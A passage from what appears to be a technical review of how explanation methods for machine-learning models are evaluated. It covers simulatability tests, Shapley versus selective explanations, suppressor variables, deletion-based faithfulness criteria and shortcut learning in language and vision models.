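1. A language model reads the explanation and picks out claims about the policy's behaviour.
2. It writes five tests, each with a claim, an edit to the game state and the action that the explanation implies after the edit.
3. A program makes each edit and runs the policy.
4. The score is the share of the five predicted actions that match the policy's actual ones.

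Kim and colleagues call this a measure of precision, meaning it checks whether an explanation's predictions hold, not how much of the policy's behaviour they cover. An explanation that made one narrow, correct claim could score 1 and leave nearly all of that behaviour unexplained.

The paper's own system, FAX, checks the claims in a draft answer against the policy before it writes the final version. It scored 0.46, while the best of the other systems scored 0.20. A version of FAX without the checking stage scored 0.17, although a language model rated its answers 0.99 out of 1 for both fluency and relevance.

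FAX's lead probably overstates its advantage. FAX checks claims by editing the game state and running the policy, and the benchmark tests them the same way, so its answers can report the results of edits it has already run. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that simple claims of this kind may lead to easier tests, and that they did not compare FAX with a system that had the same number of policy queries but no targeted checks. In a separate test on tabular data, they reduced the weight of tests copied from the explanation to 0.3, but they describe no such reduction for the game.

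The evaluator also makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that some edited states are too difficult for it to reason about, that some edits are invalid or vague, and that it relies on its own assumptions about the game. Running the policy prevents the evaluator from marking its own answers as correct, but a wrong prediction may still come from the evaluator rather than the explanation. With a smaller evaluator from the same family, FAX's score fell to 0.28, still ahead of the next best system's 0.17. Because the score depends on the evaluator, 0.46 is clearly not the share of FAX's statements that are true. Kim and colleagues did not check whether people would make better predictions from FAX's explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes experiments that give the prediction task to both people and language models, and a similar comparison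 would help here.

Results can also reverse with a different reader. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave five predictor models of different strengths language models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. The original models' explanations helped none of the five. After training intended to improve them, the explanations helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones.

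Prediction accuracy also depends on how the explanation is worded. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how three smaller ones would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Giving the predictor the most influential sentence raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while giving it the most influential word changed its accuracy by about a point at most. Both explanations came from the same attribution method, so the prediction task partly measured how much text the explanation quoted.

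### Prior knowledge and leaked answers

People can often predict an accurate model's outputs just by working out the true answers, as in L2X's film-review test. With the income classifier in Hase and Bansal's study, this strategy would have succeeded on about 83% of ordinary cases. Balancing the cases so that the model is wrong on half of them lowers the success rate to 50%, but it also makes the test less realistic, because users don't normally encounter a model that is wrong so often.

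Balancing isn't enough if the predictor makes the same mistakes as the target model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a task description and the class names, but no examples or explanations. The language models still scored above 0.7 on several balanced datasets. Always giving the true label would score 0.5, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the target model's errors. Adding explanations, including LIME's, usually changed their predictions little. Poché and colleagues recommend including even more of the target model's errors.

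Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in their tabular test, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no access to the target classifiers scored 0.74, more than FAX's 0.70. They then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, which made the language model's general knowledge less useful. The language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their table and 0.68 according to their text, while FAX's stayed at about 0.7.

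A no-explanation baseline controls for what participants already know, but not for what they learn about the task from the explanation. Hong and Roth tested this with explanations in which a model reasons step by step before answering. Llama's reasoning about one question improved the predictor's accuracy on Llama's answer to another question about the same passage by 24.0 points. It also improved accuracy on *other* models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Perhaps three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage rather than anything specific to Llama.

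An explanation can also give away the answer. LIME's output normally includes the predicted probability, so a participant who sees the explanation for a test case can simply read the model's prediction from it. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and prediction. Their remedy is to use separate test cases, but people must then apply LIME's weights to other inputs, where the weights may not hold. Counterfactual tests are fairer to LIME because the edited input is usually close to the original.

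Hiding the class names doesn't prevent leaks either. Poché and colleagues replaced names like "surgeon" with labels like "Class_0" so that the language models could not answer from general knowledge. They then added a deliberately useless explanation that only named the class the model predicted. It beat every real method in their comparison of concept-based explanations because it revealed which label stood for which profession. They recommend including this kind of baseline whenever a test hides the class names, so that an explainer gets credit only for doing better than a leak.

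### Right predictions from a wrong account

Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the classifier's output accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. This can happen whenever two patterns usually occur together. In the artificial film reviews described earlier, "superb" always appears with "five stars". If the classifier uses the stars and the explainer highlights "superb", participants will correctly predict the classifier's output for every review from a false account of how it works.

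The tester can choose cases that separate the two patterns, such as a review that contains both "superb" and "one star". Participants who believed the explanation would then predict a positive output and be wrong. This works only for alternatives the tester has thought of, and the edited reviews may be unlike any the model receives in use.

An incomplete account may be enough for some users. A film distributor who wants to know which reviews the classifier will mark as positive loses nothing by believing that it relies on the word "superb", as long as the reviews keep following the same pattern. A bank that has to give an applicant the principal reasons for a refusal needs more, because the notice has to state what the model used.

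## What counts as the correct explanation

A tester who knows exactly how a model works still has to decide what a correct explanation of its output would be. Camburu and colleagues show this with a rule that scores film reviews:

1. If the review contains "very good", return 0.9.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6.
4. Otherwise, return 0.

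The rule gives "The movie was good, it was actually nice." a score of 0.7. The score would be the same without "good", so one could argue that "nice" is the whole explanation. But the score would still be 0.6 without "nice", so one could also argue that "good" is part of the explanation.

### Additive and selective explanations

These two answers correspond to two kinds of explainer. An *additive explanation*, such as LIME or SHAP produces, divides the output among the features. A *selective explanation*, which L2X looks for, is a small subset of features sufficient to give the same output. Ideally, no smaller part of the subset would also be sufficient. For this review, the selective explanation is {nice}.

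The additive explanation comes from Shapley values, which average each word's effect on the score over both orders of adding the words. "Good" raises the score by 0.6 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added after "nice", an average of 0.3. "Nice" raises it by 0.7 if it is added first and by 0.1 if it is added after "good", an average of 0.4.

The two kinds disagree more sharply about "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good.", which scores 0.9. Three words can affect the score, and there are six orders in which to add them:

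| Order | Added by "good" | Added by "nice" | Added by "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| good, very, nice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| nice, very, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 |

The selective explanation is {very, good}, the phrase that triggered the score. It leaves out "nice", which has the second-highest Shapley value, and includes "very", which has less than a third of the credit of "nice". (One sentence in the 2019 paper attributes the ranking with "good" and "nice" on top to the selective view, but the paper's figure has the two the right way round.)

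Camburu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of explanation describes. Shapley values average over a neighbourhood of the review, including versions without "very" or "good", where "nice" matters. The selective explanation describes the review as it stands.

Each kind of explanation leaves out something a user might want to know. A different model that adds 0.3 for "good" and 0.4 for "nice" would give the first review the same score and the same Shapley values, but it needs both words, whereas the original rule needs only "nice". The selective explanations, {good, nice} and {nice}, show this difference. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, also give a case where the selective explanation leaves out words the model used. A model adds up the scores for a beer's appearance (1), smell (0.6) and taste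 (−0.6). Smell and taste cancel out, so the minimal sufficient subset contains only the words about appearance, although the model took all three into account. They suggest that users may understand a model better with both kinds of explanation.

Some researchers have tried to show that one kind of explanation is the correct one. Lundberg and Lee told people a story about three colleagues who scored 5, 4 and 0 and earned money as a team according to the best score. Everyone divided the money 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee's paper doesn't report the number of participants or their instructions. A story about pay also prompts people to think about fairness, and someone asked why the team earned 5 might just name the top scorer.

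*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values "fundamentally flawed" as explanations because they can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. Whether that is a flaw depends on the meaning of "irrelevant". In the first review, "good" is irrelevant if a relevant word must belong to a minimal sufficient subset, but relevant if it only has to affect the score when other words are missing.

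Axioms don't settle which explanation is correct. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof favours Shapley values only for someone who wants the three properties it assumes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that common axioms are too restrictive. When a model is smooth and close to linear, three of these axioms together force every attribution method that satisfies them to give nearly the same answer as Input × Gradient. They instead define attributions for very simple functions and extend them to complex models. Different starting attributions lead to different existing methods, so someone still has to choose where to start.

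### A feature the model needs but the label doesn't

Additive and selective explanations both describe the model. A third standard is based on the data instead. Under this standard, a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label.

Suppose one microphone picks up a person answering "yes" or "no" together with the hum of a fan, and a second microphone, next to the fan, picks up only the hum:

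$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Here $s$ is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the hum $n$ is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the person says. The model $x_1 - x_2$ equals $s$, so it is always right. The best possible accuracy is 67% with $x_1$ alone and 50% with $x_2$ alone, which is the same as guessing.

A feature like $x_2$, which improves predictions without being predictive itself, is a *suppressor variable*. Most explainers give it credit. For example, if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the model outputs −1, and the Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$ when missing features vary independently. If missing features take values consistent with the known ones, each feature gets −0.5, because either feature alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely.

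Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this a serious fault. People use explanations to check models, make scientific discoveries and decide what to change in the world. Haufe and colleagues argue that all of these uses rest on the assumption that the highlighted features are associated with the label. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, an accurate model corrects for age. A doctor who sees age highlighted may conclude that age is a risk factor, or may reject a good model because age shouldn't matter. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute solely to remove its influence from other features.

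They also question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. If the fan gets louder, both readings change by the same amount, so the output stays the same. Over any set of real recordings, the output is statistically independent of $x_2$.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) turned this standard into a benchmark in *XAI-TRIS*. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds and counted only the pixels of the shapes as important. Some backgrounds were white noise, in which pixels are independent. Others were smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, so pixels just outside a shape become suppressors. They tested 16 explainers on three kinds of model, using only images that the models classified correctly.

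Most scores were lower on smoothed backgrounds. On two of the four tasks with these backgrounds, a simple edge detector that ignores the model outperformed nearly every explainer. Clark and colleagues conclude that explainers have trouble separating suppressors from the truly important pixels. They treat crediting suppressors as an error because users often expect highlighted features to be related to the label, and because false highlights can lead people to mistrust a model unjustifiably or draw wrong conclusions about a disease. They add that a tester can objectively measure whether highlighted features are related to the label.

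The opposing argument is that $x_2$ matters to the model, whatever its relation to the label. If someone unplugs the second microphone, the hum stays in the output and the model starts making mistakes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that attributions can be faithful to either the model or the data, and that the choice should depend on the application.

On this view, the explainers may have scored lower on smoothed backgrounds because they were faithful to the model. In the simplest task, a linear model classified 100% of images correctly on smoothed backgrounds and 89.7% on white noise, although the shapes were slightly fainter on the smoothed backgrounds. The model was probably using pixels around the shape to estimate and subtract the background, in which case a faithful explainer should highlight some of those pixels. The edge detector's success supports the same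 reading. Its output does not depend on the model, so a test on which it scores well is not measuring faithfulness.

The association standard also has trouble with features that are informative only in combination. In one XAI-TRIS task, every image contains both shapes, each of which is either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the label depends on whether the two match. Each shape is as likely to be added in one class as in the other, so on its own it is as uninformative as the hum. The two shapes are informative together, but so are $x_1$ and the suppressor $x_2$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms that a suppressor depends on the label once $x_1$ is known. Clark and colleagues can still separate the shapes from the suppressors because their definition also admits features linked to the label "by construction". This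 works for artificial images but not for real data, whose construction is unknown.

Haufe and colleagues concede that there can be several notions of a correct explanation, and that a developer who wants to remove unused features needs to know everything the model uses, including suppressors. This position is weaker than calling credit to $x_2$ an error in every case, but it is better. An explanation that credits $x_2$ is wrong if it claims to identify features related to the label, but correct if it claims to identify what the model needs.

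### Removing the correlations first

Suppressors exist because features are correlated, so removing the correlations before training might eliminate the problem. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, using small XAI-TRIS images, 16 explainers and five transformations. Most of the transformations *whiten* the data, which means they turn the features into new ones that are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

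Three of the transformations raised the average scores on smoothed backgrounds nearly to the level of white noise, but the improvement was inconsistent across explainers and models. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening does not fundamentally prevent explainers from crediting suppressors. In a mathematical analysis of a two-feature problem, only partial regression removed the suppressor's weight from the best linear model. This result does not extend to more features, and on the images partial regression was one of the two least effective transformations.

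Partial regression replaces each feature with the part of it that cannot be predicted from the others. With the two microphones, it turns $x_1$ into $s$, so the model no longer needs $x_2$. But computing the new $x_1$ still requires the second microphone. The subtraction now happens in the preprocessing instead of the model, so an explanation of the model alone will leave it out.

### Criteria that delete features

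Researchers often have a real network and no reference answer of any kind. They can still keep or delete the highlighted features and run the network again, as Hesse and colleagues did with FunnyBirds. For an explanation that names a set of features $R$, two common criteria are

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

Here $x_R$ keeps only the features in $R$, and $x_{\setminus R}$ keeps everything else. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the features in $R$ preserve the output on their own. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing those features lowers the output.

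The two criteria can disagree even about the simple rule for film reviews. These are the results for four possible explanations of the second review:

| Named words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.2 | 0 |
| very | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| very, good | 0 | 0.2 |
| good, nice | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness may decide in advance which explanation wins. Sufficiency ranks {nice} above {very}, because "nice" alone still scores 0.7 and "very" alone scores nothing. Comprehensiveness reverses this order, because deleting "very" lowers the score to 0.7 and deleting "nice" changes nothing. With two words, sufficiency ranks the selective explanation, {very, good}, above {good, nice}, the two words with the highest Shapley values, and comprehensiveness again reverses the order.

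*Infidelity* applies to explanations that score every feature. It compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$I$ is a random change to the input. When it represents deleted words, $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of their attributions. Lower is better.

The result depends on which words the tester deletes. Deleting the three relevant words one at a time lowers the score by 0.2 for "good", 0.2 for "very" and 0 for "nice". An explanation with those numbers has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values have 0.063. If the tester deletes all three words together, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 0.9 and have an infidelity of 0. The other explanation predicts a fall of only 0.4, so its infidelity is 0.25.

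Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation first. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features and three explanations of one output. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

### Inputs nobody would write

Deleting words can also leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data. Without "nice" and "good", the second review becomes "The movie was, in fact, it was very." The rule still works on this text, but a trained network might give it a low score because the sentence is broken. The tester would then mistake the effect of bad grammar for reliance on the missing words.

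Camburu and colleagues (2020) show that deleting a word can mislead even when the model is fully known. Their example is a rule that scores only a beer's smell and assigns each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer. The rule gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." a score of −0.3 because of "peculiar". Deleting "Tastes" makes the rule assign "horrible" to the smell, and the score falls to −1. As a result, "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", although the rule does not score taste.

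The selective explanation, {peculiar, smell}, is better here, but deletion can cause errors in selective explainers too. Suppose a similar rule scores only taste, and the review is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." Deleting everything except "Tastes" and the second "amazing" makes the rule apply that "amazing" to the taste. The two words are therefore a sufficient subset, even though the second "amazing" had no effect on the original score. Shapley values do better on this review, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

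One remedy is to fill the gap with values that are plausible given the rest of the input. This avoids impossible combinations, such as the "teenage grandmothers" of *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), but it can give credit to features the model ignores. In the artificial reviews where "superb" always appears with "five stars", a tester who removed the stars but kept "superb" would fill in the missing stars as five. A network that reads only the stars would then still give its full score, so the two clues would share the credit equally. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Adler and colleagues see credit for such indirect influence as an advantage, while Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical.

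*Rational Shapley Values* suggests that impossible inputs matter less to someone who only wants to map how the model behaves than to someone who wants to understand the wider system and doesn't want to penalise the model for handling cases far from its training data badly. That is sensible, but on a real network, a tester who accepts strange inputs still can't easily tell whether the output fell because the feature was missing or because the input was strange.

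### Letting the purpose decide

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to compare criteria like these. They break each one into three parts: the altered inputs with which it compares the original, the response from the model that counts in the explanation's favour, and the method of combining the results. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form, including these four:

| Criterion | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
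|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the named features remain | The output stays high | None needed |
| Comprehensiveness | The named features are missing | The output falls | None needed |
| Infidelity | Random changes | Attributions predict the size of the change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features are missing | Larger total attributions go with larger falls | Correlation |

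Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight criteria share the idea that a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model's behaviour. But an explanation such as {very, good} could mean that the score depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it, and nothing in the explanation shows which. They conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified, and that whoever chooses a criterion has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

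They apply this to credit notices, using a procedure proposed by Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference profile's score among those factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

The purpose of the notice helps determine which reference profile to use. The bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile near the approval threshold, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short of approval rather than how they differ from an excellent customer. The official interpretation of the regulation also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing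 score as one acceptable method.

Knowing an explanation's purpose is less help in deciding whether it is correct when factors interact. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but have no effect alone. Late payments raise the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5.

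| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting the utilisation figure alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of those. If the utilisation figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

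Ranking the factors by individual improvement isn't clearly better. The notice would then name credit history and utilisation, but correcting both improves the log-odds by only 4, compared with 5.5 for late payments and inquiries. The best pair to correct is late payments and only one of the two interacting factors, which improves the log-odds by 7, but a notice naming this pair would leave out the other interacting factor. Shanklin and colleagues also note that individual improvements miss redundant factors, as removing one bird part at a time does. If either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, correcting just one brings no improvement, so both score zero.

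They ask the bank to explain why dividing joint effects is the right way to choose which reasons to disclose, but they don't propose a rule to replace Shapley values. This leaves the bank some freedom to favour a purpose that suits it. However, the official interpretation requires reasons to describe factors "actually considered or scored", so a bank could not leave out a suppressor merely because it has no association with default.

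Some explanations are wrong by every standard that concerns the model, even though those standards differ. One example is ranking "movie" first for the second review, since adding or deleting "movie" never changes the score.

### The standard behind each reference answer

Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5. Without a stated standard for correctness, nobody can tell how much of that disagreement is error.

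For readable models, the tester can calculate the correct explanation under any standard but still has to choose a standard. For example, if Ribeiro and colleagues' recall test were run on the four-line rule, an explainer that named only "nice" for the first review would have 100% recall against a ground truth of {nice} and 50% against {good, nice}.

With artificial data, the usual ground truth is a list of relevant features. Camburu and colleagues note that additive and selective explanations happen not to conflict on Chen and colleagues' tasks, though the original comparison doesn't mention the issue. If a designer added correlated noise for realism, scoring against the list would penalise explainers that correctly identify suppressors. FunnyBirds avoids this by measuring the network's own response, but its main measure of importance is the comprehensiveness of a single part, so it favours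 explainers that measure the same thing.

Testers who assume that a network behaves sensibly expect it to use the features that people associate with the label. An annotator who marks the signs of a disease will probably not mark the patient's age, and one who outlines a bird will not outline the patch of sky that shows how bright the light was. A network that uses these features to correct for age or lighting is not taking a shortcut and may perform better as a result, but an explainer that highlights them will still get a lower score.

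The reference answer in the prediction task is the model's output, but the choice of test cases still favours one kind of explanation over another. Suppose participants have seen explanations of the second review, and the tester asks what it would score without "very". From the Shapley values, they can estimate 0.9 − 0.117, or about 0.78, which is close to the true 0.7, while from the selective explanation, {very, good}, they can infer only that the score should fall. If the tester instead asks about a new review that contains "very good" but not "nice", participants can infer the correct score of 0.9 from the selective explanation, while someone who adds up the Shapley values for "very" and "good" will predict 0.53.

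## Whether accurate models use the evidence people expect

Two common ways of scoring explainers depend on accurate models using the evidence people expect. In one, testers assume that the model behaves reasonably. In the other, they compare an explainer's highlights with annotators' marks and treat the result as a measure of faithfulness. Both use the expected evidence as the reference answer, so an explainer loses marks for revealing that a model relies on something else. The prediction task avoids this problem because its reference answer is the model's own output. Participants who learn that a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting" will predict its outputs better, even if the word seems an odd one to rely on.

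### Words that give away the label

Much of the early evidence concerns natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). Most people would expect an accurate model to compare the two sentences.

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, by reading photo captions, which served as premises, and writing one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It classified 67% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset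 with more varied texts, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

To find the words responsible, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

$$\text{PMI}(w,\ell)=\log\frac{p(w,\ell)}{p(w)\,p(\ell)}$$

This is zero if the word $w$ and the label $\ell$ are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. "Outdoors" scored high for entailment, "tall" for neutral and "sleeping" for contradiction, probably because the workers looked for easy ways to write each kind of sentence. Replacing "beach" with "outdoors" gives a sentence that must be true, "tall" adds a detail the caption doesn't settle, and "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity. The instructions probably contributed too, since their example of an entailment was "There are animals outdoors."

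No single word accounts for the 67%. "Sleeping" appears in only about 3% of the contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues.

The result shows that a shortcut was available, but not that networks with access to both sentences used it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full networks scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such networks rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. That is probably right, but a network that used only those clues should have failed most of the hard examples, and this one got most of them right. Some easy examples may also be easy for good reasons, since a dog really is an animal, as Gururangan and colleagues point out.

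### Patterns in the data and patterns the model uses

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) looked more directly at a network that was given both sentences, by applying a word-deletion explainer to it. "Sleeping" and most of the other telltale words received high importance, often the highest in the input. This is useful evidence about the network, but it can't establish which explainers are right because it assumes that the word-deletion explainer is.

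The surname "Kolstad", which appears mostly in newsgroup posts about electronics, raises the same difficulty. When Poerner and colleagues ran LRP on a convolutional network, LRP marked the name, but the human annotator had not. They argue from this example that an explainer should reflect what the model attends to, not what people attend to. Scoring LRP against the annotator would penalise an explanation that may well be faithful. This remains uncertain because the name's link with electronics is a fact about the data and doesn't show that the network used the name. Camburu and colleagues also call such penalties unreliable.

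Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test whether a model uses a pattern, after first establishing that the pattern exists in the data:

1. They take inputs that contain the pattern, such as a negative word in the hypothesis.
2. A language model edits each input to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and a second language model checks the edit.
3. They measure how much the target model's probability for the associated label changes.
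4. They count the pattern as used if the probability falls reliably and by more than a small threshold.

They found ten patterns in MultiNLI. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them, but RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining, used only six. Neither used a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten. So a strong pattern in the data is poor evidence that a particular model uses it, and one model may use a shortcut that another trained on the same examples does not.

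In a check of 100 edits, six had not kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

### Larger models and better data

RoBERTa, an older model, had better pretraining than its predecessor BERT, which weakened one shortcut but not another. On HANS, a test set built to catch models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa 74%, where guessing would score 50%. Models that detect toxic online comments tend to associate mentions of groups such as Muslims or women with toxicity, and RoBERTa did no better than BERT on this task. On the combination of group and label with the lowest accuracy, it scored 56% and BERT 59%.

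Shortcuts persist in much larger language models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the nouns from inference examples, which takes away information people need to answer. Models that answered directly, whatever their size, still kept 36–72% of their performance on MultiNLI. They kept much less on ANLI, a dataset whose writers were trying to fool a model. All eight language models showed the same shortcut pattern on new examples they could not have memorised. Only a model that reasoned before answering did not show the gap between the datasets. This suggests that reasoning may help, but the evidence comes from a single model.

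*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes models that used grammatical form as a shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts, using a fixed sentence pattern for each subject area. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, completed 93% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern but only 42% in a pattern borrowed from another area. A model with 13 billion parameters relied on the shortcut about as much, scoring 94% and 40%.

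Shaib and colleagues introduced that shortcut deliberately, so they also tested models without this fine-tuning. On a sentiment task, the score of OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the instruction followed another task's sentence pattern. On an inference task, Llama-4-Maverick's score fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. The problem therefore also occurs in models that weren't trained to have the shortcut, but its size varies a great deal between models and tasks.

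Newer data isn't necessarily cleaner. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also succeed using only the hypothesis when a language model wrote it. A classifier trained on one language model's data also did well on other models' data, so the models seem to leave similar clues.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading 2025 models on questions about images from six standard benchmarks, but withheld the images. The models kept, on average, 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, and often described the missing image in confident detail. The researchers then took a small language model that cannot process images and fine-tuned it on questions about chest X-rays. It beat both the leading models and the radiologists on new questions.

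The 70–80% figure is a little too high as a measure of what models can do without the image, because it includes lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that scores 60% with images would keep 42% of its accuracy by guessing. As with the hypothesis-only classifier, a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. But the X-ray result means that high accuracy on those questions is weak evidence that a model used the X-ray.

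Larger image recognition models also still rely on background shortcuts. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, compared 18 versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. They placed objects on 20 kinds of background and used heat maps to judge whether the background had caused each error. One of the largest versions classified 61.6% of these images correctly, and one of the smallest 47.9%. But they attributed 17.8% of the large version's errors and 14.0% of the small one's to the background, or about 7% of all images for each.

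Agarwal and colleagues recommend better training data and conclude that it matters as much as size, but their figures give this mixed support. When objects appeared at different sizes, a CLIP version trained on the curated DataComp dataset made a smaller share of background errors than the same architecture trained on LAION (30.2% against 35.5%). For a smaller architecture, the DataComp version did worse than OpenAI's original (50.7% against 38.2%), although it also used a slightly higher image resolution. These figures rely on heat maps from the researchers' own explainer, so they aren't independent evidence of what CLIP used.

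### Where the assumption holds up

Some tasks offer few shortcuts, and a tester can find out which ones. So the findings above don't show that accurate models usually ignore the expected evidence.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a useful way of thinking about it. Suppose a model that ignores the image learns to predict the answer from the question as well as possible. Its expected loss exceeds that of the best model with access to both by exactly

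$$\beta = I(A;V\mid Q)$$

$\beta$ is the information that the image $V$ carries about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. When $\beta$ is close to zero, training hardly rewards the model for using the image, but when it is large, a model that ignores the image can't do well.

Across ten subject areas, the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. These gains set a minimum for how much the model relies on the image, because each point of accuracy lost without it requires the model's answer to change on at least 1% of the questions. A model that loses 77 points therefore gave a different answer on at least 77% of them, so a tester can safely assume that the image matters. One that loses 1.2 points might have changed its answer on barely more than 1%. The minimum doesn't show which part of the image matters, so it would not justify marking down an explainer that highlights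 the background.

Performance on altered data can test more specific assumptions. Someone who suspects that a classifier recognises cows by the grass can test it on images of cows on beaches. If accuracy doesn't drop, the suspicion was probably wrong, at least for those images.

A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because altered data often differ in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues examined an earlier benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set, in which the difference in accuracy is attributed to unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but according to their heat maps, the background accounted for only about 6% and 7% of those errors. Far more errors involved confusing similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs. The evidence again comes from their own explainer, but it is a reason not to attribute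 every failure to a shortcut.

Ravuru and Srivastava offer some support for the assumption in sentiment analysis, the example people most often use to illustrate it. They found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels in two sets of film reviews, then removed them without changing the reviews' sentiment. BERT's predictions depended on none of the 13 patterns they could test. They had expected this because such words are central to the task.

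This result is consistent with a model that responds to sentiment in general rather than to a few memorised words. The model may still use shortcuts such as reviewers' names or film titles, because the candidates were all sentiment words. The result also wouldn't be evidence against an explainer that highlighted "wonderful", since the edited review presumably still contained other praise.

### Training models to use the expected evidence

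Some researchers try to make the assumption true during training. In *explanation-guided learning*, the training loss has a second part based on evidence that people have marked:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{evidence}}$$

The first part rewards correct labels, the second encourages the model to use the marked evidence, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. If this worked reliably, plausible explanations from a model trained this way would be good evidence of how it made its decisions.

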